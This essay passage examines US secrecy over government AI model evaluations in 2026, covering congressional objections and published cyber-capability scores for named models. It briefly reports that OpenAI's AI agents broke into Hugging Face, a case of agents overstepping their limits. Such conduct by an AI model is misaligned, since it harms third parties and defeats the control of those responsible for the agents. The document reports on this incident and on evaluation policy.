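The administration has explained little of its reasoning, but the case for secrecy is strong. The Congressional Research Service compared the order's treatment of advanced models to controls on "dual-use" technologies such as lasers and sensors, which have both civilian and military uses. Governments do not normally publish exact measurements of how well a new weapon works, and by June 2026 some AI models could carry out long cyber-attacks with little or no human help.

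Publishing a score can help attackers. If the NSA reported that one model was much better than its rivals at breaking into hospital networks, criminals would know which model to try to misuse, and foreign spies would know which to steal. The harm would be greatest just after a test, before hospitals had repaired their systems. Withholding results for 30 days while trusted partners find and fix weaknesses could prevent attacks.

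The tests may be secret for good reason. A realistic test might use a software flaw that nobody has fixed, or a technique that the NSA uses against foreign governments. Even a list of the tasks a model solved could reveal these. If the threshold for a covered model were public, a developer could also avoid scrutiny by adjusting its model to score just below it.

Keeping results private may also make a company more willing to hand over an unreleased model with its protections switched off. Because the government cannot compel companies to take part, it may reasonably prefer a secret test to no test.

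These are strong reasons to withhold test tasks, thresholds and any weakness that attackers could still use, but much weaker reasons to withhold everything. It would not help a hacker to know that the institute tested a model on certain dates, or to read a short account of a safeguard failure that the company has already fixed. In December, the UK government chose to warn publicly about the Zero Energy results, which gave companies a chance to prepare.

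Concentrating the information in secret government systems also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that a collection of sensitive details about models and cyber threats could become a target for attackers.

### Objections in Congress

Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June, within three weeks of the first report of the halt (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The Associated Press, however, dated Congress's questions about the halt to August.

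Budd accepted much of the case for secrecy. He praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that foreign adversaries might steal American technology or plant malicious instructions in it. He asked the administration to let the institute keep working alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers build on the institute's methods and look for weaknesses it missed.

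That is a good argument about research, and the institute's 2024 reports support it. They described the testing methods in enough detail for outsiders to find mistakes in the results. But "to the extent possible" lets the officials who had reportedly ordered the halt decide what to release, and Budd did not propose criteria for that decision.

In a sharper letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on 13 August, Khanna objected mainly that the institute had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The president's own AI Action Plan had directed it to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna also asked Lutnick to justify the reported block on model assessments, the changes of leadership and the removal of documentation.

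Khanna appears to be right about censorship. The institute's July report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, has sections on general abilities, cyber skills, hijacking and safeguards but none on propaganda. National security does not explain this gap well, because publishing evidence of Chinese censorship would not help anyone attack an American network.

Both men drew their main examples from Chinese models. Neither argued at any length that people who use ChatGPT or Claude need to know what their government found in those products. A group of senators came closer to that argument in an August letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They wanted a public framework, set in law, that companies and their customers could understand. They also asked the administration for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The institute could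 do the same with its test reports, publishing its conclusions and keeping the dangerous details in a classified annex.

In November, the Associated Press published the former officials' account of staff reporting informally to the White House. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money, both of which it needed. The story is evidence of a change in who supervises the staff, but it includes no example of anyone changing a finding.

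### What the government still published

The US institute still published at least two assessments of Chinese models in July, more than five weeks after the Journal's story, and one of them includes scores for named OpenAI and Anthropic models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concerns a model whose weights anyone can download. The institute tested American models for comparison and printed their scores:

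| Test | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing attacks on known flaws | 57.2% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 21.4% |
| Hacking challenges | 65.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 39.3% |
| Rewriting software in another language | 80.1% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 41.7% |
| Science problems | 83.0% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 74.5% |

In the first test, the institute gave each model 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The models had to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack they could, and the score is the share of possible steps they achieved. Mythos Preview scored 16.5 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5, a difference of more than ten standard errors. This is convincing evidence that Mythos Preview is better at this kind of attack, although all the flaws were in one piece of software.

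GPT-5.5 scored 4.9 points higher than Mythos Preview on the hacking challenges. The test used 285 challenges, compared with 40 in the 2024 reports, so each score has a standard error of less than three points. Without pairing the results by challenge, the gap between the scores has a standard error of about 3.9 points, so a 4.9-point lead is too small to settle which model was better. A challenge-by-challenge comparison might settle it, but the institute did not publish one.

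These are real government findings about American models, and the institute obtained them with the companies' outer layers of protection switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Their publication also weakens the broadest argument for secrecy. If an exact score for Mythos Preview's skill at developing attacks was safe to publish in July, it is hard to see why every conclusion about an American model's safeguards should be too dangerous to publish.

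The report is about GLM-5.2 and includes the American models for comparison. The institute tested the public versions of several Claude models and GPT-5.5 for resistance to misuse. In its written findings, it mainly noted that the American models did better, for example by answering fewer sensitive biology questions. It did not discuss their weaknesses individually.

The institute finished the assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, according to its announcement (CAISI, 2026). The report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value "as of July 17", so someone edited it on the day of release. There is no public record of who reviewed it during those nine days or what else they changed.

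On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of the two main tests used the same 41 Chrome flaws. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

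The other test was the UK institute's 32-step exercise, The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had a way in. They also reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting any of this.

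The written results do not name the American models or the companies that made them. The institutes mention four publicly released models that had completed The Last Ones, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. In May, the UK institute had reported six successes in ten for a version of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had given that model only to selected organisations, so it may not be one of the four.

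The institutes worked quickly despite the secrecy. They published the Kimi K3 assessment a week after Moonshot released the model and before its weights were due to be available for download. They updated the page on 12 August.

Officials most likely stopped reports about American models but allowed reports about Chinese ones. That would fit the institute's mandate to support American industry and the president's instruction to evaluate Chinese models. But the reported instruction may have been narrower than the Journal's sources suggested, or someone may have approved these two assessments as exceptions.

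The US government has published findings on OpenAI and Anthropic models since June, but only as comparisons in assessments of Chinese products. It does not appear to have published a report devoted to a model from either company, or test results for any of their models before release. The most recent OpenAI and Anthropic models in the July table are GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The table has no scores for the models that Anthropic had to suspend in June, or for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

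### Relying on the company's account

When the US institute tests a new model and publishes nothing, customers depend on what the developer chooses to publish. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card reports a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex, but readers cannot use the institute's July table to check this because it has no scores for GPT-5.3-Codex.

If a company described a finding too favourably, the institute's staff would know, but they would apparently need permission to correct it in public. Journalists and rival companies would have no official text to compare with the company's version. An omission, such as the missing US result in the ChatGPT Agent card, is even harder to detect.

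Companies sometimes publish a lot about their own failures. Protect Democracy contrasted the government's silence with how OpenAI responded when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report within about six weeks. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the agents' work. The criticism of the government is fair, but the public got this independent analysis because OpenAI chose to let the investigators in.

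President Trump seems comfortable with this reliance on companies. In September he asked leading AI companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, the Associated Press reported. By November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

The classified process could leave the public with even less than a company's account of the findings. If the NSA shares a classified assessment with a developer, the developer probably cannot quote it in a system card. The company might be able to tell customers only that the government had tested its model. A less honest company could hint at a good result, and nobody with access to the assessment would be free to deny it.
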